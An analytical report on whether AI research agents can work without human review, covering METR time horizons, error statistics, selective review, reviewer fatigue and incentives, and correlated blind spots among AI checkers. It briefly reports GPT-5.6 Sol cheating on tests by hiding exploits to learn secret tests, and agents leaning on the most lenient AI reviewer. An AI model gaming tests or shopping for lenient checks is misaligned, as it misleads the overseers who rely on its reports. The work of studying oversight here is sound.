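The measured value is below the prediction every time, and the gap is widest for the newest model. Some of the gap could be noise. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the later estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But even the bottom of that interval, 5 hours, would predict an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 37 minutes, which is still more than METR first measured.

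Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model, the shape κ, to let the failure rate change during a task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ means failures come disproportionately early. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord accepted the correction and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

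A declining failure rate is good news for very long tasks but bad news for high reliability, since short tasks fail more often than the half-life model implies. Here is what each assumption gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 97.1% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 5 h 9 min | 40 min | 14 min |
| Slightly declining (κ = 0.9) | 4 h 32 min | 28 min | 9 min |
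| Strongly declining (κ = 0.6) | 2 h 25 min | 5 min | 50 s |

So the 14-minute figure is probably optimistic. The 50-second figure is also doubtful, because it extends a curve far beyond the success rates that anyone has measured well. Hamilton also thinks even the best systems keep a baseline rate of random error on easy tasks. If that rate were 2%, they couldn't reach 99% reliability on any task, however short.

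METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the other horizons.

It is also unclear whether the declining failure rate means that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each task, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. The high-rate tasks go wrong even when they are short, and nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the low-rate ones. The combined failure rate then declines even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

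METR's data contain a mixture of this kind. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao uses repeated runs like these to separate the two explanations. Zhao's results for five frontier models in METR's original dataset are evidence against a failure rate that declines within a task. But they rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in METR's newer dataset the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

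A company may need less human review when an agent is more reliable on some tasks than on others. If the agent is dependable on an identifiable third of its two-hour tasks, the company could stop reviewing that third, whereas it would have to review all of them if the agent had an even chance of succeeding at each one.

Time horizons for newer models are harder to interpret. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's June estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found, for example, that the model had hidden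 exploits in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

All of these horizons come from self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole. An agent's 97.1% horizon is therefore likely to be shorter on research than on METR's tasks.

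### How many clean cases prove the point?

A company that wants to drop review needs evidence that its agent's reliability is above the threshold. If the agent makes no errors in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%. With a true error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

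The 97.1% threshold allows an error rate of 2.86%, and supporting it takes about 105 cases without an error. For an error rate of 0.1%, Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995. By comparison, METR (2026) used five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR wasn't trying to establish an error rate, but a perfect record on five cases would be compatible with an error rate of 45%.

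The number of clean cases needed grows with the loss from an accepted error. Combining 3/n with the break-even formula gives n ≈ 3(1 − m)L/c, so if an accepted error costs $1 million, the system needs about 10,500 clean cases in a row. If checking each case costs as much as an ordinary review, the whole demonstration costs 3(1 − m)L, regardless of c. In the running example that is $21,000, about the loss from two accepted errors.

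Spending $21,000 to test the agent on 105 cases may be a good investment if many outputs follow. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time. Each unreviewed output then saves $200 but adds an average of $70 in losses that review would have prevented, so the company recovers its $21,000 after about 160 outputs. But although this agent is comfortably good enough to go unreviewed, it has only a 35% chance of getting through 105 cases without an error. If it fails, the company will have to pay for a larger sample that tolerates a few errors.

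The calculation also assumes that someone knows the right answers. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors can report no errors in a run that contains some. Allowing for this raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.3/n, and the number of cases needed from 105 to 150. Even the higher bound is too low if the reviewer never catches some kind of error.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI models on document work from financial services and found an error in the study's own answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same mistake as the key. All of the study's automated checks had passed, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible.

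The cases must be independent too. Lonkar warns that pages from one bank statement shouldn't count as separate trials. In AI research, one line of code in a shared evaluation harness could make 105 experiments all right or all wrong, and they would then be closer to one case than to 105. It is also unclear how much of the old record still applies to a new version of the model.

### Reviewing only the doubtful outputs

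A company can use selective review, in which the system attaches a confidence to each output and a person checks only those below a cut-off. The break-even formula then applies to each output separately, so an agent that is less than 97.1% reliable overall can still do a lot of work that nobody needs to check.

For example, suppose an agent returns 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. It marks 40 as low-confidence, 9 of them wrong, and 60 as high-confidence, 1 of them wrong. With the same costs as before, reviewing the 40 low-confidence outputs costs $8,000 and prevents $63,000 of losses on average. Reviewing the other 60 would cost $12,000 and prevent $7,000 of losses on average.

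| Policy | Cost of review | Expected loss from accepted errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Review everything | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Review the 40 low-confidence outputs | $8,000 | $37,000 | $45,000 |

This depends on wrong answers mostly getting lower confidence figures than right ones. To use 97.1% directly as the cut-off, the figures must also be calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 97% are right about 97% of the time. A system that gives 90% to every output and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for deciding which outputs to review.

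The confidence must apply to what the company is accepting. Lonkar points out that well-calibrated confidence in each word of a document does not give a calibrated probability that the document is right. Similarly, an agent might be justifiably sure of every line of its code and every number in its results table and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the ranking matters by having 16 agent systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of agent and reviewer to 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which cases were wrong. These results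 are evidence that selective review can save work, but because the 76% target is far below 97.1%, they provide little evidence about when an agent could do without review.

Ahuja's study set a stricter target of at most 1% of items wrong after review. When a plain AI tool stated no confidence, a person had to review all of its output, because they had no way to choose which items to check. When Ahuja made the tools cite their sources and state a confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, although accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% instead of 96.2%). The error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups and exceeded it in the other three.

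The confidence figures did worst when the task was summarising long company filings with a source for each claim, which resembles research more closely. A randomly chosen right claim had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing which outputs were wrong can also make the results look too good, because it allows picking the cut-off that would have caught the errors with the least work. For the tools that stated a confidence, this made the review burden look like 40% rather than 49%. Ahuja got the 49% figure by setting the cut-off on half of the cases and applying it to the other half. Chatrath and colleagues also fix the cut-off before testing it on fresh cases, and they require the lower confidence bound on accuracy to meet the target. They calculate how good the human reviewers would have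 to be when nobody has measured how good they are.

Since the break-even point depends on the loss from an error, a single review cut-off for all outputs is wasteful. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses AI agents to extract facts from published battery experiments and sets a separate cut-off for each group of facts. People review almost every entry for a battery's chemistry and capacity, which later analyses depend on, while the system accepts more of the descriptive details without review. Zhu and colleagues calculate the remaining error rate as if reviewers were always right. In the example of 100 outputs, perfect reviewers would leave 1 error, but reviewers who miss 30% of the errors in what they check would leave 3.7.

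Selective review doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If an agent wrongly concludes with high confidence that no signal can work, no person will review that conclusion. The outputs people do review won't reveal such errors, because the agent gave those outputs low confidence. The company would also have to check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs and apply the 3/n rule to that sample alone. To support a claim that at least 97.1% of the unreviewed outputs are right, it would need to check about 105 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors.

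## Can human reviewers keep up, and do they still catch errors that have become rare?

The calculations so far assumed a fixed price for the reviewer ($200) and a fixed miss rate (30%). Both will probably change as agents improve. Reviewers will have less time for each output unless their numbers grow as fast as the output. There is also evidence from other fields that people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer.

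### Review as the slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days, and one of them (5%) goes on review. If agents did the other 19 days' work instantly, the project would still take a day, so it could go at most 20 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If people still do a share h of the original work at the old speed, and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

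1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If review is 5% of the original work (h = 5%), agents that work 10 times faster make the project 6.9 times faster, and agents that work 100 times faster make it 16.8 times faster. If review is 20%, the project can be at most 5 times faster, however fast the agents are.

Hiring more reviewers would let a company run more projects at once, but each project would still wait a day for its review. These waits slow a research loop because the next experiment often depends on the last result.

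Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain why code review became a bottleneck for its engineers. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers used to spend 10% of the week reading each other's code, reading eight times as much with the same care would now take 80% of the week.

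In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) shows why hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which they fall behind if the load keeps compounding. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito designed it for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A company can limit its own agents' output, though it would lose some of the speed it wanted from them. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that the average validity of those patents is lower.

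### Where the extra work went at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.) The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

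The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
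| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, although they reviewed a smaller share of the total. They commented on 21% of a volume that had grown to 3.1 times its original size. That equals about 65% of the original volume, or roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as they had commented on before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving pull requests without comment, which the median reviewer did about twice as often as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of the new, larger volume.

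The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. Perhaps the missing reviews had never caught much, the automated reviewers made up for them, or errors got through without prompting a quick fix. The last possibility is serious in AI research. If an edit accidentally gives one model 5% more training, the program still runs and nobody has a reason to undo the change.

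This was also a single company building a commercial product, with no limit on AI spending. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code closer to AI research, in public repositories from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those pull requests as in early 2024, and 36% as many on pull requests with traceable AI use.

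Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew 2.8 times. Multiplying these figures is crude, but it suggests that the total amount of commenting stayed about the same or rose slightly while the code nearly tripled. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them. For accounts that submitted hundreds of pull requests, though, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell below 30%.

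Other open-source projects seem to skip review more often. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. The evidence from inside AI companies is mainly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Why people miss rare errors

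A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues published experiments in which people searched images for a target, as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

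*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes a common explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target give up sooner, after looking at less of the image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that training doesn't remove it.

The effect is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was to include occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which in research review would be false rejections. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*,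 distributing monetary rewards unequally improved detection of rare targets, but rarity influenced performance more than reward did.

None of these experiments involved research review, which differs from visual search in important ways. An airport screener knows what a knife looks like, while a reviewer may not know what kind of error to look for. The reviewer can also run the code or ask for another experiment. But in both tasks, the person decides when to stop looking. Older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the expert decides to move on. It's plausible that reviewers who have found no errors in the last fifty reports will stop reading the next one sooner. We don't know how much sooner, so the 7% and 30% figures shouldn't be used as estimates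 for research reviewers.

Even if they did apply, they would change the case for review only slightly. With a $200 review and a $10,000 loss from each accepted error, raising the miss rate from 7% to 30% lowers break-even reliability only from 97.8% to 97.1%. Break-even reliability falls much further only when reviewers miss nearly everything. That can happen, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. At 95%, break-even reliability would be 60%.

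### Whether looking is worth the reviewer's effort

Reviewers may also choose not to look closely. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicant's maths ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an international numeracy test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always.

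Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and judged them more accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence, but not on the yes-or-no decisions. On average, recruiters with an AI still did better than those without one.

The experiment's evidence that people put in less effort when they trust an AI is stronger than its evidence that a worse AI gives better results. It also provides little evidence about rare errors, because even the better AI was wrong 15% of the time. The recruiters' bonus for accuracy was at most $20, so they had much less at stake than a researcher who will build on the result.

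In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong is large enough to justify the effort. Reviewers can therefore stop checking at a much lower level of AI reliability than the company would want, because an error they accept might cost the company $10,000 and cost them nothing.

The company could try to close the gap with pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton modelled this and found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

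Suppose the company can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus for each right one. A careful review catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $50. If the agent is wrong with probability p, careful review raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by p, so the bonus has to be at least $50/p to make careful review worthwhile.

| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct output |
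| --- | --- |
| 10% | $500 |
| 1% | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 |

The company would have to pay this bonus on nearly every output, including those the agent got right by itself. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the expected payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p for any linear scheme of this kind. Even with more elaborate schemes, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors disappear, as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output.

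In practice, many reviewers care about being right, and some will use the result themselves. The paradox also depends on what the company pays for. A bounty for each error caught would have to be just as large, but the company would pay it only when there was an error, so it would cost $50 per output on average. However, reviewers might go months without earning anything, and they would have a reason to dispute good work.

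Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If 10% of outputs contain a planted error, a $500 bonus for catching each one makes careful review worthwhile, however rare the agent's own mistakes are. The average cost is again $50 per output. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might reduce the prevalence effect, but the evidence from medicine is discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Planting errors in research would also take skilled work, because someone has to write a flaw that looks like one the agent would make and ensure that nobody relies on the doctored result.

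### Two cost curves

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that, across the economy, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Companies still have a reason to use this unchecked work, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

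Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. They describe a "Missing Junior Loop," in which automating routine work leaves fewer experts to do verification later, because people become experts by doing that work. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse," in which today's experts turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

The first curve has the most evidence, at least for tasks that a program can score. On such tasks, METR has measured rapid growth in the length of task that agents can complete. A company's bill can still rise because it gives the agents more to do. At a company studied by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold but was still only about $19, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's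 time.

The claim that human verification will remain slow is partly an assumption. The hours in a day are fixed, but how many results a person can check in an hour depends on their tools. The code-review figures fit the theory, since each person wrote about as much review as before while output multiplied. But neither study measured how long a proper review takes, and selective review can already reduce the number of outputs that need one.

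AI assistance could make human review cheaper or less valuable. A tool that traces where a number came from, or points to the lines most likely to be wrong, can lower the cost of each review by shortening it. A tool that removes errors before the person sees the work doesn't change the cost of a review, but leaves fewer errors for it to catch. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If a similar filter removed a third of a research agent's errors and cut its error rate from 3% to 2%, the average loss that a $200 human review prevents would fall from $210 to $140. The company could then reasonably drop the human review, if the filter worked as well as it appeared to. Catalini and colleagues doubt that such filters can be trusted, because AI systems may share blind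 spots.

The claim about future experts rests mostly on the model. The nearest evidence is a set of randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging afterwards than those who didn't. But learning one library is much narrower than developing expertise over a career, and Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice with AI to help people gain expertise faster.

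The Codifier's Curse is also in some tension with the second cost curve. If experts' recorded judgements are good enough to train their replacements, some verification should become cheap too. The gap between the curves then persists only if the automated replacements are less trustworthy than the experts.

### Two reasons to stop reviewing

Human review prevents little loss when errors are rare, but also when reviewers miss nearly all of them. A company could mistake one situation for the other. Take two companies that each pay $200 per review and lose $10,000 on each accepted error:

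| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that are wrong | 10% | 0.25% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 98% | 20% |
| Outputs rejected for a real error | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Average loss prevented by a review | $20 | $20 |
| Average loss per output without review | $1,000 | $25 |

Neither company should keep paying $200 for a review that prevents $20 of losses. Company B can stop reviewing and rely on its agent. Company A can stop reviewing too, but its agent is no more reliable than before, and each output it accepts will cost it $1,000 on average. It needs to find a better check or stop relying on the agent for this work.

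Their rejection records look identical, so company A's managers could easily mistake their situation for company B's. Planting 50 errors would show the difference, because A's reviewers would catch about one and B's about 40. Bodkin and colleagues propose another test, the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work. No frontier lab has yet piloted these audits.

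## Can AI systems check their own work or each other's?

AI review costs so little that its price hardly affects the decision to use it. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best AI reviewer cost about 30 cents a paper and missed 29 of 100 planted errors. If each accepted error costs $10,000, then by the break-even formula a 30-cent review with that miss rate pays until the agent is right 99.996% of the time. False rejections lower that figure, but AI review will often still be worth buying. It is harder to establish whether AI review catches enough errors to make human review unnecessary.

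### From rereading to rerunning

The simplest check is for an agent to reread its own work. The agent whose edit accidentally gave the new model 5% more training would still have its earlier reasoning in front of it, so if it had assumed that a slower schedule naturally takes longer to finish, it would probably assume so again. Rereading can catch slips, though. One of the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, rechecked the statistics and found an error.

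A fresh copy of the same model can review the work without seeing that reasoning. The company starts a new session, supplies only the finished report (perhaps with the code) and asks the copy to referee it. The copy has not given an earlier answer that could bias its review, but it had the same training, so it probably has the same gaps in knowledge. Rereading and review by a fresh copy are both forms of self-verification.

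The company could also use a model from another developer, which may have different gaps because it was trained differently. Or it could take a vote among several models. Another option is a debate, in which the models criticise each other's answers before a judge decides. If only one model detects the extra training steps, it would be outvoted, but in a debate it could point to the line of code responsible.

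A reviewer that can run programs doesn't have to rely on reading. If it thought to print and compare the number of steps in each training run, it would see that the numbers differ, whatever it believed about schedules.

### What a checker has to be able to do

None of this helps unless the checker can tell right from wrong better than chance. As before, let q be the probability that an output is right, m the checker's miss rate and a the share of correct outputs it rejects. The chance that an accepted output is right is

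q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + (1 − q)m)

Checking raises the share of outputs that are right only if the checker rejects a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. A checker that rejects 30% of both right and wrong outputs doesn't lower the error rate, even though it looks strict. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, it accepts 63 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 10% of the accepted work is still wrong.

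In this formula, m is the checker's miss rate on errors made by the particular agent being checked. A checker might catch 80% of the errors in a benchmark but hardly any of the agent's, because the agent has already fixed the kinds of mistakes that a similar model can detect.

The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues report from separate experiments that frontier models now succeed at tasks more often but are still poor at telling which ones they have done successfully.

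### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the company accepts an output only if all three accept it. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all of them with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 5% of all errors lie in a shared blind spot, where all three checkers miss them for the same reason. Each checker still misses 20% overall, so it misses 15 of the other 95 errors in every 100, or 15.8%. All three miss 0.158³ of those 95, which is about 0.4. Adding the 5 in the blind spot means that all three miss 5.4% of errors, nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers.

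| Number of checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with a 5% shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers after the third achieves almost nothing. A company that tested each checker separately would measure a 20% miss rate in both cases, so it couldn't tell which column applied to its checkers.

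Whether the checkers share a blind spot can decide whether human review is worthwhile. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each of three checkers independently rejects 10% of the right ones. All three accept 656 right outputs. On average, they also accept 0.8 wrong ones if their misses are independent, or 5.4 if they share the blind spot, which gives error rates in accepted work of 0.12% and 0.8%. If an accepted error costs $100,000, a $200 human review that misses 30% of errors is worth its cost when more than about 0.29% of accepted outputs are wrong. The company would therefore drop human review if the misses are independent and keep it if the checkers share the blind spot, provided that people can see the errors in that blind spot.

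Requiring all three checkers to accept also rejects 27% of the good work. A majority vote would reject only 2.8% of it, but would miss 10.4% of errors even if the checkers were independent, and 11.4% with the blind spot.

### How far models' errors overlap

Most measurements of how much models' errors overlap come from multiple-choice questions, where it's easy to see whether two models made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

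*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that only a few models chose. A debate might do better if its judge could recognise the right argument when only one or two models made it.

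Models from different developers still share some errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The test was exploratory and found only about a dozen shared errors, too few to establish that the overlap exceeded chance.

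*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures shared errors more broadly, across 38 models and ten benchmarks. Its score is 0 when two models share wrong answers only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. The average was about 0.14. The estimate of chance already allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose, so a low score doesn't rule out the shared errors a company would worry about in a checker.

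They also looked for a way to choose models whose errors overlap less. They estimated how differently two models write by testing how much one model's text helps compress the other's, adjusting for how often each character appears. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs scored 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess overlap but did not eliminate it.

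All four studies test models on producing answers. A model may still notice a mistake in someone else's work that it would make itself, so models' errors could overlap less when they check answers than when they produce them.

### AI reviewers on papers with planted errors

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI reviewers catch errors by planting altered equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experimental designs in papers from eight fields. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview is a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. When GPT-5.5 was given the whole paper with a single prompt, it caught 59.8%.

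Nguyen and colleagues ran six models inside OpenAIReview, and Litvak lists results for eleven systems, so both tests also show how many errors all the reviewers missed. The middle column of figures below gives the product of the individual miss rates, which is the share of errors that all the reviewers would miss if their misses were independent.

| Test | Missed by the best system | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, as measured |
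| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Litvak, 11 systems | 29% | under 0.02% | 7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 6 models | 28.4% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

Some dependence was inevitable, because Litvak's eleven systems include several versions of the same models and some errors are hard for any reader to spot. But a company that multiplied its checkers' miss rates would have underestimated how often they all miss the same error, by a factor of more than 20 in one test and more than 300 in the other. The errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were the seven omissions mentioned earlier, which is consistent with a shared blind spot.

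Combining different models still cut the share of missed errors, from 29% to 7% in Litvak's test and from 28.4% to 16.7% in the other. Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no more errors than running it once, although different settings might have produced more variety. If that holds generally, using several copies of the same model to check work is little better than using one.

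We don't know how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. If real papers contain more omissions than Litvak planted, the share of errors that every system misses would be higher.

### Tools, instructions and false alarms

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tests how much running code helps a reviewer find errors. It uses 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and one comparison gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without tools. On the astrophysics papers, tools raised detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. On the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer calculations to check, tools made no significant difference. The reviewers had only the papers to work from, so these results provide little evidence about how well a reviewer would do if it could rerun the experiments.

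Claude also did not always use the tools it had. When its only instruction was one sentence asking for a referee's report, it wrote no programs to check the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions it wrote 21, but it still never opened a cited paper, although it could have. SKEPTHICAL, a reviewer built by the team behind the benchmark, has to retrieve the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%.

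The same benchmark suggests that checkers can be nearly independent if they use different procedures. SKEPTHICAL and the Claude set-up with tools and detailed instructions were among the best at finding numerical errors, but their detections had a correlation of only about 0.04, even though both relied partly on the same Claude model. SKEPTHICAL mostly missed errors in statements it had never selected for checking, and another reviewer would have no reason to skip the same statements. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 45 numerical errors, but it is more hopeful than the pooled figures.

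False alarms are harder to assess. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven issues per paper on the unaltered copies, and adjudicators judged only 3% to 4% of these clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the frontier systems, 30% of these mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

However, a valid comment isn't necessarily a reason to reject a paper. Another AI checker, used for *To Err Is Human* (2025), found an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, more than half of them in mathematics or formulas. If a company rejected every paper that drew a comment, it would accept almost nothing. Deciding which comments matter takes judgement that research agents seem to lack.

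### What the agents did with their own reviews

In the shadow evaluations, experts rejected both agents' papers even though the agents could get plenty of criticism beforehand. Each agent could send its draft to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the draft and a conference review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

In their self-reviews, the agents never accepted a draft over fifteen rounds, and they found many of the same faults as the experts. The self-review of the tabular-data paper raised the expert's main objection, that failure with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". For the other paper, the expert and the self-review both objected to the hand-picked personality traits.

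Kirgis and colleagues think the agents responded with caveats instead of new experiments partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The self-reviews were also milder than the experts' reviews, mostly recommending a "weak reject". Any review is a weaker check if the agent can choose which reviews to believe. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

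Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the self-reviews. The result therefore doesn't show that the self-reviews were accurate and the agents merely failed to act on them. Calculating a false rejection rate would require some good papers, and Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish whether the reviews reflected the papers' quality.

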